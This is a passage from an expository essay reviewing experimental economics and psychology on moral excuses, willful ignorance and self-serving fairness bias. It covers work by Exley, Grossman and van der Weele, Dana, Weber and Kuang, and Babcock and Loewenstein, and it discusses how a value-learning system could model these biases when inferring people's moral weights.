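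In Exley's study, participants on average valued a risk-free $17.30 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for themselves, so a donated dollar was worth about 58 cents of their own money. With a 5 percent risk, they valued the charity lottery as much as a sure donation of about $15.90, but at only about $6.80 of their own money, or about 43 cents per donated dollar. A learner that pooled both kinds of choice would estimate a value between the two, depending on how many of each it had seen.

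Under Ridout's model, 58 cents would be the least that these participants thought they could decently give. The 43 cents would be an upper limit on how much they truly valued a donated dollar, since a better excuse might have lowered the figure further.

This interpretation requires changing Ridout's own account of the experiment, which supposes that people can justify a choice only by valuing a dollar for charity at least as highly as a dollar for themselves. In Exley's main sample, 87 percent of participants would give up a guaranteed $10 only for a donation of more than $10. They could not cite risk as a reason, so they must have thought that a decent person could value the donation less than Ridout supposes.

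The most informative comparison adds a second choice in which the same excuse would work against the person's self-interest. A cautious person avoids risk both to a donation and to their own payoff, whereas a person looking for an excuse avoids the first and accepts the second. The hiring experiment used the same method when it swapped the candidates' qualifications. But the system has to identify what might serve as an excuse before it can construct the second choice. It also has to track what the person has already said or done, because someone who has just shown a dislike of ambiguity can't use ambiguity as an excuse a moment later.

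### Whether the true preference is a moral value

Ridout acknowledges that the model may be too extreme, because the person never weighs a principle against what they would give up by following it. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses a small donation to a university over none, but gives nothing once a large donation is also an option. The model can reproduce this with a suitable set of justifications, but Ridout thinks it more natural to suppose that the person wanted to look generous and gave up when that became too expensive. Batson's participants, who all took the better task once electric shocks were possible, raise the same difficulty. The model can accommodate their choice only if they thought a good person could put avoiding shocks ahead of fairness. If the model allows a new justification whenever a principle becomes harder to follow, it loses much of its explanatory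 power.

The term "true preference" poses a more serious problem for value inference. It means what a person would choose if they did not have to justify the choice, which may differ from their moral commitments. Marta's true preference ranks the stranger's company last, but she may see this as an aversion she would be glad to lose, and she may believe in the rule that makes her sit with the stranger. Ridout warns against treating the true preference as a measure of welfare. People may be better off when they follow their principles, and even those without lofty principles may enjoy being thought virtuous.

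A system that acted on Marta's true preference would resemble the agents in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, who carried out selfish decisions for other people. Marta sat with the stranger only because she had to answer for her own choice, and the system would remove that need.

Marta's justifications may be standards she holds herself to or only arguments she expects other people to accept, so they are not simply her moral values either. Ridout's model covers both. Varying the pressure to justify her choice can help to separate them. If the stranger can see her choosing between the rooms, Marta may no longer feel able to use the second film as an excuse. As the pressure rises, her true preference should stay the same while the set of justifications shrinks. A standard she still follows when nobody can identify her is more likely to be her own than one she follows only when observed,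 which may be a concession to her audience. Exley's participants chose anonymously and still gave more when they had no excuse, so at least part of what restrained their self-interest did not depend on other people knowing what they had done. Whether a system should call their excuses errors depends on whose standard defines an error, which cannot be determined from the choices alone.

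## The view that people trade gain against morality and image

In Ridout's model, Marta never takes an option she can't justify, however much it would earn her. Economists more often assume that she will take it if the gain is large enough. On their view, she wants money, cares to some degree about what the stranger gets, and likes to think of herself as a decent person. She weighs these wants against one another as she might weigh rent against the length of a commute. If so, her splits and unpressed buttons aren't mistakes, and a learner that corrects for either will get her values wrong.

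### Signalling to oneself

*Self-signaling and self-control* (Prelec and Bodner, 2003) explains why people might want to look good even when nobody is watching. In its model, people can't discover by introspection how generous or disciplined they are. Their disposition influences their choices, and they learn about it only from those choices, so a choice can bring good or bad news about the person who makes it. Prelec and Bodner call the pleasure or pain of this news diagnostic utility and add it to outcome utility, which is what the person gets from the outcome itself. For example, a generous taxpayer may feel better than a selfish one about a tax that goes to charity, but neither learns anything about their own character by paying it, because neither had a choice.

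Their clearest evidence is an experiment that Quattrone and Tversky published in 1984. Participants held a hand in cold water for as long as they could stand it. They then heard a lecture about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and supposedly changes how well people tolerate cold after exercise. Half heard that a bad heart raises tolerance, and half that it lowers it. After a minute on a treadmill they repeated the test, and the vast majority changed how long they kept their hand in the water in the direction that suggested a healthy heart, although doing so does nothing for the heart. Most were unaware of trying to influence the result. The experiment shows that people will change their behaviour to get good news about themselves, but it concerns health, so it doesn't measure how much money they would give up to feel generous.

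Prelec and Bodner assume that people see through their own motives, so in their model small donations do not make people feel altruistic. Suppose that giving 25 cents to the poor did. The feeling alone would be worth 25 cents, so people with no concern for the poor would give too. The donation would then be no evidence of altruism, and anyone who understood this would get no pleasure from it. Prelec and Bodner concede that the assumption may not be psychologically accurate. It separates their account from Batson's, in which full-blown hypocrisy requires self-deception, because a self-signaller can know exactly what she is doing and still gain from it.

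### The image utility function

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole built a similar model of generosity in 2006, and Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, adapted it to people who avoid finding out whom they hurt. When information is free, each option is worth

own payoff + w × benefit to others + μ × E[w | action]

The first term is the money the person keeps. The second is what other people get, multiplied by the moral weight w. In the third term, which represents image, E[w | action] is the average moral weight of the people who would do the same thing knowing the same facts, and μ is how much the person cares about that average. Someone with μ = 0 acts only on the first two terms.

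The average has to matter to somebody, who may be another person or Marta herself later. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, describe the second case as two selves, one of whom looks back with imperfect recall. The later Marta remembers what she did and what she knew, but not how she felt about the stranger, and she judges herself as she would judge anyone else.

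Batson's planner also had an image bonus, but of a fixed size. Here the bonus depends on who else does the same thing. If everyone flips a coin, including selfish people, flipping one is no evidence of how much weight a person gives morality, so it brings no bonus.

### The hidden-information game

Marta's button comes from an experiment that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) report in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One person chooses between option A, which pays that person $6, and option B, which pays them $5. The stranger's payoff depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game the computer has drawn.

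| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A (decider / stranger) | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B (decider / stranger) | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

The decider can press a button at no cost to see which version it is, or choose without looking. Deliberately avoiding the information is called willful ignorance.

When the payoffs were visible and interests conflicted, 26 percent of deciders took the $6. If the other 74 percent had cared only about the outcome, they would all have pressed the button to learn which option was fair. Yet when the payoffs were hidden, 44 percent of deciders chose without looking. Counting those who looked and then took the $6 at the stranger's expense, 53 percent acted in a way that a preference for the fair outcome can't explain. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people share in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair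 to themselves or to others. The deciders were anonymous and the strangers never learned whether they had looked, so self-image is the likelier motive.

### Why ignorance protects self-image

An obvious objection to this explanation is that if Marta knows she chose not to look, her ignorance should reflect on her as badly as open selfishness would. In the Enron fraud trial, the judge told jurors they could treat a defendant who had deliberately closed his eyes to a fact as someone who knew it.

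Bayes' rule shows why the two can differ. Suppose that half of all people are generous, and that every selfish person and a quarter of the generous ones stay ignorant. Out of 1,000 people, that is 500 selfish and 125 generous ones, so someone who stays ignorant is generous with probability 125/625, or 0.2. Someone who looks, sees that the stranger will get only $1 and still takes the $6 is generous with probability 0, if no generous person ever does this. Ignorance therefore damages Marta's image by lowering the probability that she is generous from 0.5 to 0.2, but open selfishness would lower it to 0.

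Bayes' rule cannot be applied to an act that nobody performs, and in this example no selfish person looks. Grossman and van der Weele assign such an act the worst possible image and note that a few selfish people looking out of curiosity would be enough to justify this choice.

A probability of 0.2 is still too low to explain why people choose not to look when the odds are even. If Marta looked, she would find half the time that her interests and the stranger's align. She would then take the $6, do the stranger a favour and have the image of someone who looked. With these numbers, anyone who would share after seeing a conflict is better off looking.

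The result changes if many selfish people look too. They lose nothing by looking, so suppose that three quarters of them press the button out of curiosity. The people who stay ignorant are now 125 selfish and 125 generous people, so the probability that one of them is generous is 0.5. Those who look and find that interests align are also half selfish and half generous, and only the people who give up $1 after seeing a conflict are certain to be generous. Let generous people have a moral weight of 0.2 and selfish people a weight of 0. Marta is generous, with μ = 1.5.

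| What Marta does | Own payoff | w × stranger's payoff | Image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $6 without looking | 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 6.75 |
| Looks, sees a conflict, takes $5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 6.30 |
| Looks, sees a conflict, takes $6 | 6 | 0.20 | 0 | 6.20 |
| Looks, sees no conflict, takes $6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 7.15 |

If Marta looked and saw a conflict, she would share, because sharing is worth 6.30 to her and not sharing is worth 6.20. Looking is worth the average of 6.30 and 7.15, which is 6.725, and not looking is worth 6.75. She doesn't press the button because she knows that pressing it might lead her to give up a dollar. She can also truthfully tell herself that she would have shared if she had known. A generous person with the same moral weight and μ = 3 would look, since looking would be worth 6.95 and not looking 6.90. The figures are invented, but they meet all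 the model's conditions together, since each person does what is best for them and each image is accurate.

In Grossman and van der Weele's full model, people differ in how much weight they give morality, and only those above some threshold look at the information. This fits the finding that people who ask for the information are on average more generous than people who receive it without asking. It also fits bargaining experiments in which people are less likely to reject an unequal offer if the person who made it had chosen not to know the other side's payoff.

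### Tests of the model

Explaining known results is easier than predicting new ones, so Grossman and van der Weele ran two experiments for which the image model predicts different results from a model in which people care only about outcomes.

An experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara varied when people could look. One group could press the button before choosing, as in the original game. The other group said what they would do in each version of the game, and could then find out which version was real. Someone who cares only about outcomes has more reason to look before choosing, when the information is useful, than afterwards. The image model predicts the reverse, provided that people are curious, because ignorance no longer protects the image of anyone who has already said they would take the $6 in a conflict. In the first group, 54 percent stayed ignorant, compared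 with 26 percent in the second. Within the second group, people who would always take the $6 looked about as often as people who would share, so most people seem to be curious when looking has no downside.

The second group also had to enter a choice for each version of the game, which made them think about the stranger's payoff. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect attention to that payoff as well as concern for image.

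The other experiment, in Frankfurt, is harder to explain in that way. Participants had to click either to reveal the payoffs or to keep them hidden, so nobody could stay ignorant by default. When ignorance cost €0.50, 4 of 33 deciders (12 percent) paid for it. Someone who cared only about the outcome would not do so, and people rarely pay for something through inattention. The sample is small, though, and the true share could lie anywhere between 4 and 28 percent. Recipients also rated a decider who took the larger sum in ignorance as more social than one who took it knowingly, which agrees with the model's ranking of the two images.

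Of the 11 participants who stayed ignorant when both options were free, three wrote afterwards that they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two that they wanted to avoid having to be nice. But three people who had looked and then chosen selfishly claimed they had been ignorant, presumably to look better to the experimenter, so anonymity had not completely removed concern about social image. Earlier tests, including one by Grossman, had found no evidence of self-signalling in giving.

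### How common willful ignorance is

Later experiments leave little doubt that people behave this way. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), the first meta-analysis of the subject, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others. People behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

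Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 published studies that used versions of the original game. Across these studies, 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45 percent) stayed ignorant, almost exactly the original figure. But the rate in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent, and a value-learning system would encounter that variation in practice.

People look at the payoffs more often when the information is cheaper or sharing costs them less, and less often when they are in a hurry. Surprisingly small changes in presentation also matter. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to look, and it fell again when the computer revealed the payoffs unless they objected. In another, it fell when the button for revealing the payoffs and the choice between them appeared on separate screens, although an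 earlier comparison of the same kind had shown almost no difference. Minor rewording has had large effects in pilot studies, and several studies have found no effect of willful ignorance, including one in Norway and some in settings where people had reason to trust each other.

The image model can account for the effect of defaults. Leaving a button alone looks more innocent than clicking "don't show me", so actively choosing ignorance weakens the excuse. In support of this reading, Grossman and Hua point out that people readily choose to find out, even when ignorance is the default, if ignorance no longer excuses a selfish choice. However, a person who is not paying attention would also be more likely to look if the screen required a decision, even with no image to protect.

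Some people even avoid information in order to be kind. In a few experiments, participants could choose whether to see their own payoff, and some left it hidden so that it wouldn't tempt them. Grossman and Hua call this behaviour rare and fragile, but a learner that treated all ignorance as an excuse would mistake it for selfishness.

### Inattention as a rival explanation

People who don't look choose selfishly more often. Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, criticise the 2023 meta-analysis for inferring from this that selfishness is why people don't look. To someone who hasn't looked, either option gives the stranger $3 on average, while A pays the decider a dollar more. A decider who overlooked the button, or didn't bother to press it, would therefore take A however much weight they give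 to morality.

*Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) used a game in which ignorance couldn't excuse anything. The decider's payoff went to another participant, so the decider chose between the same pairs of numbers, with the same button, but had no money at stake and no selfish choice to excuse. Across six studies with 6,421 people, between 62 and 73 percent stayed ignorant when their own money was involved, and between 41 and 56 percent did so when it wasn't. Image concerns therefore accounted for only 14 to 34 percent of the ignorance in the ordinary game.

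Exley and Kessler tested whether people simply pay less attention when they have nothing to gain. In another version of the game, the decider received both payoffs, so not looking meant risking one's own money, and 55 percent still didn't look. Making participants choose actively whether to look cut ignorance in the ordinary game from 65 to 21 percent. But it produced a similar fall, from 45 to 20 percent, in a game where the money belonged to other people and their interests never conflicted. Image can't explain the second fall, so it need not explain all of the first. Indifference to the stranger doesn't explain the ignorance either, since 97 percent of participants chose the option that was better for both people when they could see which one it was.

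tho Pesch and colleagues put the same people through several situations, which allowed them to ask who avoids information and when. Their 878 American online workers divided money between themselves and a charity, or between two charities. In a third setting, one option was plainly better than the other. Participants stayed ignorant in 23, 20 and 13 percent of cases. Of the ignorance choices involving their own money, 41 percent came from people who looked in both other settings, as image-protectors should. A third came from people who never looked in any setting, which suggests inattention. Another 19 percent came from people who looked only when there was no trade-off to make, and who may dislike such decisions whoever benefits.

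Estimates of how much ignorance comes from image concern depend heavily on the method.

| Method | Share of ignorance due to image |
|---|---|
| Exley and Kessler: excess of ignorance over open selfishness | 40–56% |
| Exley and Kessler: own money compared with other people's | 14–34% |
| tho Pesch and colleagues: the same comparison | 9% |
| tho Pesch and colleagues: people who avoided looking only when their own money was at stake | 41% |
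| tho Pesch and colleagues: as above, counting only those who shared when the payoffs were visible | 21% |

The first method is the least reliable, because it counts every inattentive person who would have shared as protecting an image. The last may be too strict, since a person who takes the money even in the open can still prefer not to see the harm. Each participant in the 2026 study also made only one choice of each kind, so a single lapse could put someone in the wrong group. Image seems to be a motive for a minority, roughly between a tenth and two fifths.

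Another result favours the signalling account over a simpler explanation based on selfishness. About 17 percent of participants in the 2026 study shared with the charity when they saw the payoffs but took the money when they could avoid seeing them, while 3 percent did the reverse. On a separate measure of concern for others, the first group scored below the people who always shared and above those who never did. The model predicts this because very generous people want the information and completely selfish people have no image worth protecting.

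### Small cheats and the self-concept

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed self-concept maintenance, a version of the image account in which people are less calculating. They argued that people cheat only a little, so that they can profit and still think of themselves as honest. Someone who takes a dollar from the collection plate when no one is looking may therefore still see themselves as honest, whereas in Prelec and Bodner's self-signalling account they learn that they are a thief just as surely as if they had taken the whole plate.

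The best-known evidence for the theory was that people cheated less on a test after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. Verschuere and colleagues repeated that experiment in many laboratories in 2018 and did not find the effect. One experiment's failure to replicate doesn't refute the theory, but related research gives it little reliable support. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš (2024) analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that only about 38 percent of the significant ones would replicate. Of the 61 articles that reported more than one test, 11 had results too uniform to be credible. The field has also had fraud allegations and retractions. A system designer would do better to rely on the hidden-information experiments, which many independent teams have repeated, than to assume that everyone has a fixed allowance of guilt-free cheating.

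### The error model

The planner for this account combines the image utility function with noisy rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × (own payoff + w × benefit to others + μ × E[w | a]))

The learner estimates w and μ together, then drops the image term and keeps w as the person's moral weight. A learner with no image term can't explain both of Marta's choices with a single w. Sharing in a conflict costs her $1 and gives the stranger $4 more, so someone without image concerns would share only if w were above 0.25. The same person would need to look only if w were above 0.25, since anyone with a lower weight takes the $6 in both versions. Marta shares when the payoffs are visible, which suggests a weight above 0.25, but she doesn't press the button when they are hidden, which suggests a weight below it. A learner with no image term would usually treat one of these choices as noise.

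With the image term, a single weight w can explain both of Marta's choices. If we ignore slips and use the images from the example, sharing earns her an image worth $0.30, so her decision to share implies only that 4w + 0.30 is at least 1, or that w is at least 0.175. Her choice to stay ignorant implies that w is at most about 0.21. Her actual weight of 0.2 is within this range.

That calculation assumes the learner knows that μ = 1.5. If the learner assumed μ = 3 instead, the same two choices would put her weight between 0.10 and 0.175, which misses the true value. The learner therefore needs situations in which the payoffs stay the same but the effect on her image changes, for example because more people can see the choice. Situations in which she can pay to stay ignorant are especially informative, since a person who cares only about outcomes would never pay.

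The planner also has to include inattention, because a learner that attributed every unpressed button to image would overestimate μ, subtract too much from Marta's generous choices and conclude that she cares less about strangers than she does. As with convenient mistakes, the learner can check by giving her the same kind of button when she has nothing to gain. If she doesn't press that one either, her failure to press the first is weak evidence about how much she cares about image or morality.

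The image, E[w | a], is harder to obtain. It equals the learner's own estimate of the moral weight of people who do a, provided that both estimates rest on the same evidence about the population. But how many people do a depends in turn on the image it carries. The learner has to guess who stays ignorant, work out the image ignorance would then carry, predict who would stay ignorant given that image, and repeat until the guess and the prediction agree. There may be more than one such solution. Grossman and van der Weele show that their model also allows an outcome in which everyone with some moral concern looks, because people regard ignorance as worse than open selfishness. Two communities with identical values could therefore behave differently, and a planner fitted in one would give the wrong weights in the other.

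Whether to drop the image term depends partly on what the system is for. Prelec and Bodner define outcome utility as what people would get from a result if they had no choice in the matter. Marta is in that position when a system divides money for her without asking. She learns nothing about herself from its decisions, so there is a case for using w alone. In a conflict, though, a system that used w alone would keep the $6, which is worth 6.20 to her without the image term, against 6.00 for sharing. Marta would have shared if she had known the payoffs and decided for herself. If she chose the system's instructions, that choice would also be a signal, and the image term would apply again.

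May's point about the private coin flip applies here too, because the image term may contain some of a person's values. Prelec and Bodner describe a man, Tom, who is tempted by a casual sexual encounter. He resists partly because he doesn't want to be someone with that appetite, which would conflict with his moral and religious ideals. Another man, Harry, cares about the appetite only because it predicts how often he will give in. A system that subtracted the image term for either man would be left with the temptation and its immediate downsides. It would miss the ideal that helped Tom resist, whereas Harry's image term held a forecast of his own behavior.

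## The view that people hold sincere standards but misjudge their own case

On the image account, Marta knows what fairness would require and decides how closely to follow it. She may instead mean to be fair but misjudge what is fair in her own favour. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes a 1979 demonstration of this by David Messick and Keith Sentis. They asked people to suppose that one person had earned $25 for seven hours of work, and to name fair pay for another person's ten hours. People who imagined working the ten hours named $35.24 on average, while those who imagined working the seven named $30.29.

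Pay in proportion to time would be $35.71, and equal pay would be $25. The first group relied almost entirely on proportion, and the second group's answer was about halfway between the two amounts. No money depended on the answers, so neither group had a selfish act to excuse.

### The motorcycle case

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) studied the same bias with real money in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, and Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the procedure. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the motorcyclist and another plays the driver, and both receive the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Each privately writes down what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair, and guesses what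 a judge who read the same file awarded.

They then have 30 minutes to settle. Every five-minute round without agreement costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies. Each $10,000 in the case is worth one real dollar. By Autor's account, a pair that fails to settle loses $50,000 in fees between them, more than the award.

The researchers had already used this case in 1993 with 160 students, who all knew their role when they read the file. Students playing the motorcyclist predicted an average award of $38,953, while those playing the driver predicted $24,426. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report an even larger gap of $17,709 between what the two sides considered a fair settlement. Pairs who disagreed more were less likely to settle. But a stubborn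 person might both claim a lot and refuse to compromise, so the correlation did not establish that biased judgement caused the failures to settle.

The 1995 experiment therefore varied when people learned their role. One group learned it before reading the file, and the other learned it after reading the file and making both judgements, just before bargaining. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about the award and about fairness, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

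The difference in disagreement proves little by itself. The second group wrote down their figures before chance decided who would be the motorcyclist, so those figures could favour either role only by accident. The difference in settlements is better evidence. Once the bargaining began, both groups had the same file, fees and possible gains, so they had equal reason to exaggerate as a tactic. But only the first group had known, while reading the file, which side they wanted to be right. Autor's explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

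As with the investment advisers, Ridout's model offers another explanation. Someone who has just written down $30,000 as a fair settlement may be unable to justify demanding $45,000 a few minutes later. The timing result alone can't rule this out, because an honest first judgement would restrain both a sincere person and a person looking for an excuse.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and the Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems fair for the direction of the effect but generous for its size. A system designer who set the strength of the bias from the 1995 results would probably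 overcorrect. Hippel and Hoeppner also found that people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour statistically accounted for the whole effect on settlement, as the biased-belief account predicts.

### What people remember and what they count as fair

Thompson and Loewenstein had found similar gaps in wage negotiations. In their first experiment, 42 business students represented either a union or a steel company's management. The union side thought an hourly wage of $10.61 was fair, and the management side thought $10.46 was. Each additional dollar of disagreement was associated with 13.6 more days of strike, so the 15-cent gap corresponded to about two extra days.

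The second experiment had 180 participants bargain over teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000. Before bargaining, the teachers' side named a fair salary $355 higher than the school board's side did. Some pairs also received background information that other readers had judged neutral. It described, for example, larger classes, which helped the teachers' case, and tuition payments, which helped the board's. Only 22 percent of the pairs with this information settled on an even split of $25,000, compared with 43 percent of the pairs without it, because the extra facts gave people more material to build a case in their own favour.

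Thompson and Loewenstein later asked participants to list the facts. On average, participants recalled 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. They did not rate their own side's facts as more important, which seems to conflict with Hippel and Hoeppner's result. However, participants in the salary experiment rated only the facts they remembered, whereas those in the original motorcycle experiment all rated the same 16 arguments. Participants in the salary experiment might not have listed facts they dismissed while reading, in which case they never rated them.

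### Beliefs or bargaining tactics

A negotiator who says $40,000 would be fair may only be trying to get $40,000. Such strategic statements are a serious problem for evidence from real disputes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports a bias in judgements of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, but Autor lists strategic statements among that study's limitations.

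In the laboratory, the opponent never saw the figures, so exaggerating them could not win a better settlement. Participants also earned a dollar if they predicted the judge's award to within $5,000, as much as they would gain by moving the settlement $10,000 in their favour. Anyone who knowingly exaggerated their prediction would have reduced their chance of earning that dollar and gained nothing. A dollar may be too little to make people think hard. But in Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014), students acted as prosecutor or defence counsel in a simulated criminal case, and Stark and Milyavsky report that offering them 100 euros for an accurate prediction of the ruling did not make them less biased.

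Paying students for accurate predictions answers the objection that their predictions were insincere. The same method can't be used for their judgements of fairness, which have no correct answer to reward, yet these judgements matter most for a system that learns moral values. The only evidence that they were sincere is that students made them privately and earned nothing from them. Some students may still have written what they thought an indignant plaintiff would write.

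Dictator games avoid this problem, since they involve no bargaining. *Self-serving bias in fairness perception* (Wang and Liu, 2024) compared allocators with recipients and a control group in five experiments, including two with real dictator games. Allocators consistently saw splits that favoured them as less unfair, and these perceptions predicted how they divided the money. The link could also run the other way, if people who already intend to keep more persuade themselves that this is acceptable. Wang and Liu propose that the milder judgement protects the allocator's moral self-image. If so, Marta's belief may be sincere when she acts on it, even though she formed it to protect her self-image.

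### Whether people can correct the bias

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before making any judgement. Nine of the 26 pairs who made no lists failed to settle, compared with 1 of the 23 pairs who made them. The two sides' predictions of the award differed by $21,783 without the lists and by $4,676 with them. Nobody else saw the lists, so they could have changed the predictions only by changing what the students believed or what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. The second explanation is plausible because the instructions said that disputants often expect too much.

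Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they considered too suggestive and gave a similar exercise to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for the two sides. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in predictions again, but the bias in judgements of fairness persisted. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of practising lawyers, in which the exercise did not reduce overconfidence about real cases.

Warning people about the bias does not seem to reduce it. Babcock and colleagues report that people who had learned about it expected it in their opponent but thought themselves immune. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue an insider-trading case in class. Some then read a reminder to answer as "a neutral, sober observer", but it had no detectable effect on their predictions.

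*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) considers legal education and accountability as two other remedies, for a related tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when their acts serve one's own interests. Stark and Milyavsky found no significant difference between first-year and third-year students, which gives little reason to think that legal education reduces the bias. The evidence for accountability is indirect. They found a stronger bias in people with a high need for closure, who prefer any firm answer to ambiguity, and they cite research in which having to answer to others reduced that need. But people who must answer to others also have an image to protect, so accountability could replace one distortion with another.

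### The error model

The planner for this account has accurate values and inaccurate beliefs. It can use a formula that researchers have applied to simulated optimists:

perceived probability ∝ true probability × exp(ω × own benefit)

Here ω is the strength of the bias, and own benefit is how much better off the person would be if a given reading of the facts were true. At ω = 0 the person sees the facts accurately.

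Suppose the driver and the motorcyclist both believe that people should pay for the harm they cause, and the motorcycle file supports two readings equally well. In the first, the driver caused the collision and a fair settlement is $50,000. In the second, the motorcyclist was largely to blame and a fair settlement is $10,000. If the $40,000 difference counts as one unit of benefit and ω = 1, the motorcyclist gives the first, more favourable reading a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and the second 0.27. The driver reverses these probabilities.

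| Reader | Probability that the driver was at fault | Settlement that seems fair |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | 0.73 | $39,200 |
| Driver | 0.27 | $20,800 |
| Someone with no stake | 0.50 | $30,000 |

These invented figures give a gap close to the one from 1993. A learner that ignored the bias would assume that both sides had read the file correctly, so it would need a different principle to explain each side's answer. It would infer that the motorcyclist thinks injured people deserve about 30 percent more than the harm done to them, and that the driver thinks they deserve about 30 percent less.

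The formula distorts belief most when the evidence is balanced. With ω = 1, it raises the probability of a favourable reading from the 1 percent the evidence supports to only about 3 percent. The model therefore can't explain why Defever's participants took the better task after losing a clearly labelled coin flip.

It also explains only part of what Marta does with the button. In the hidden-information game, a reading in which her interests and the stranger's align is worth a dollar more to her, so with ω = 1 she would think alignment 73 percent likely rather than 50. But pressing the button is free, and if her moral weight is 0.8, the information is worth 0.59 to her even with biased beliefs, compared with 1.10 with accurate ones. At β = 1, and with no slips after she looks, the chance that she presses the button falls only from 75 to 64 percent, so a sincere optimist would usually look.

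Personal benefit may also be too narrow a predictor of bias. Spamann's students would gain nothing if their side won, yet more than half of those who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued against it. They had been assigned sides at random and, in most semesters, had spent at most 40 minutes on the case. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" because the effect persists after people give up the role and no longer have a motive to distort their view. Similarly, Thompson and Loewenstein mention that married people overestimate their share of the housework but also their share of the blame for arguments. Spouses may remember their own actions better. Exley and Kessler's participants, by contrast, stopped making convenient arithmetic mistakes when the selfish motive disappeared. A planner that included only money would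 predict no bias in an unpaid advocate, so it also needs a term for the side a person has taken.

### Comparing both roles

A learner that sees only the motorcyclist's answers can't tell a biased reader of a balanced file from an accurate reader of a favourable one. It can separate them by comparing the two roles. The log odds of a reading are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. In the example, where each side has one unit at stake,

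motorcyclist's log odds = true log odds + ω

driver's log odds = true log odds − ω

The motorcyclist's log odds that the driver was at fault are 1, and the driver's are −1. The learner averages them to get 0, or even odds, which is the reading that a person with no stake would give. Half the difference between them is 1, which is ω, the strength of the bias. The learner can then explain both settlements with the one principle that the two sides share.

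Averaging the real predictions from 1993 gives $31,690, close to the award of $30,560. But the award was one person's valuation, so the agreement may be partly luck. Landeo describes this person as a judge, while Stark and Milyavsky describe an expert with litigation experience.

The method assumes that both sides are equally biased. Spamann points out that opposite predictions prove that someone is biased, but don't show who. If the motorcyclist had ω = 1 and the driver read the file accurately, the learner would put the probability that the driver was at fault at 0.62 and conclude that $34,900 was fair. Thompson and Loewenstein's salary experiment suggests that such imbalances occur, since the background information significantly raised what the teachers' side considered fair without significantly changing the board's view. A learner can check for an imbalance by asking people who aren't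 on either side. In Spamann's class, the predictions of students who played the justices fell between those of the two sets of lawyers.

Outside the laboratory, people also choose many of their roles, so landlords and tenants may disagree about rent because they hold different principles. Averaging their views would then invent a principle that neither group accepts. Comparing Marta's judgements as a landlord with her judgements as a tenant would be safer. The two disputes should be similar but separate, because the 1995 experiment suggests that if she considered the same dispute twice, her first judgement would influence her second.

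### When the principle shifts as well as the facts

People can disagree about what is fair even when they agree on the facts, whereas the formula assumes that they agree on a principle and disagree about the facts. Messick and Sentis told everyone exactly how many hours each person had worked. In a bargaining experiment by Roth and Murnighan (1982), which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe, two players divided 100 lottery tickets. One player stood to win $20 and the other $5. When both knew the prizes, the first argued for an equal split of the tickets, and the second argued for getting 80 of them, which would have equalised their expected winnings.

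The formula can still apply if the probabilities stand for a person's confidence that each principle should decide the case. Comparing roles would then recover the weight the person gives to equality or to contribution when they have nothing to gain. However, it is harder to call the difference between the roles an error. If Stark and Milyavsky's law students had misjudged only the facts, listing the weaknesses in their case should have made their judgements of fairness less biased too. Perhaps they still misjudged which considerations mattered, or cared more about a principle when it favoured their side.

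A learner could show Marta the answers she gave in each role and ask whether she wants to change either. If she does, the learner can treat the original answer as a mistake for the same reason that Evans and colleagues could treat smoking as a mistake for the smoker who regretted each cigarette.

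## The view that good deeds earn permission for later lapses

The explanations so far mainly concern the situation in which Marta makes a choice. Moral licensing also depends on what she did beforehand. If she gave money to a food bank this morning, she may feel free to take the $8 this afternoon. A learner with data from only the afternoon would then underestimate how much she cares about strangers.

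### The original experiments

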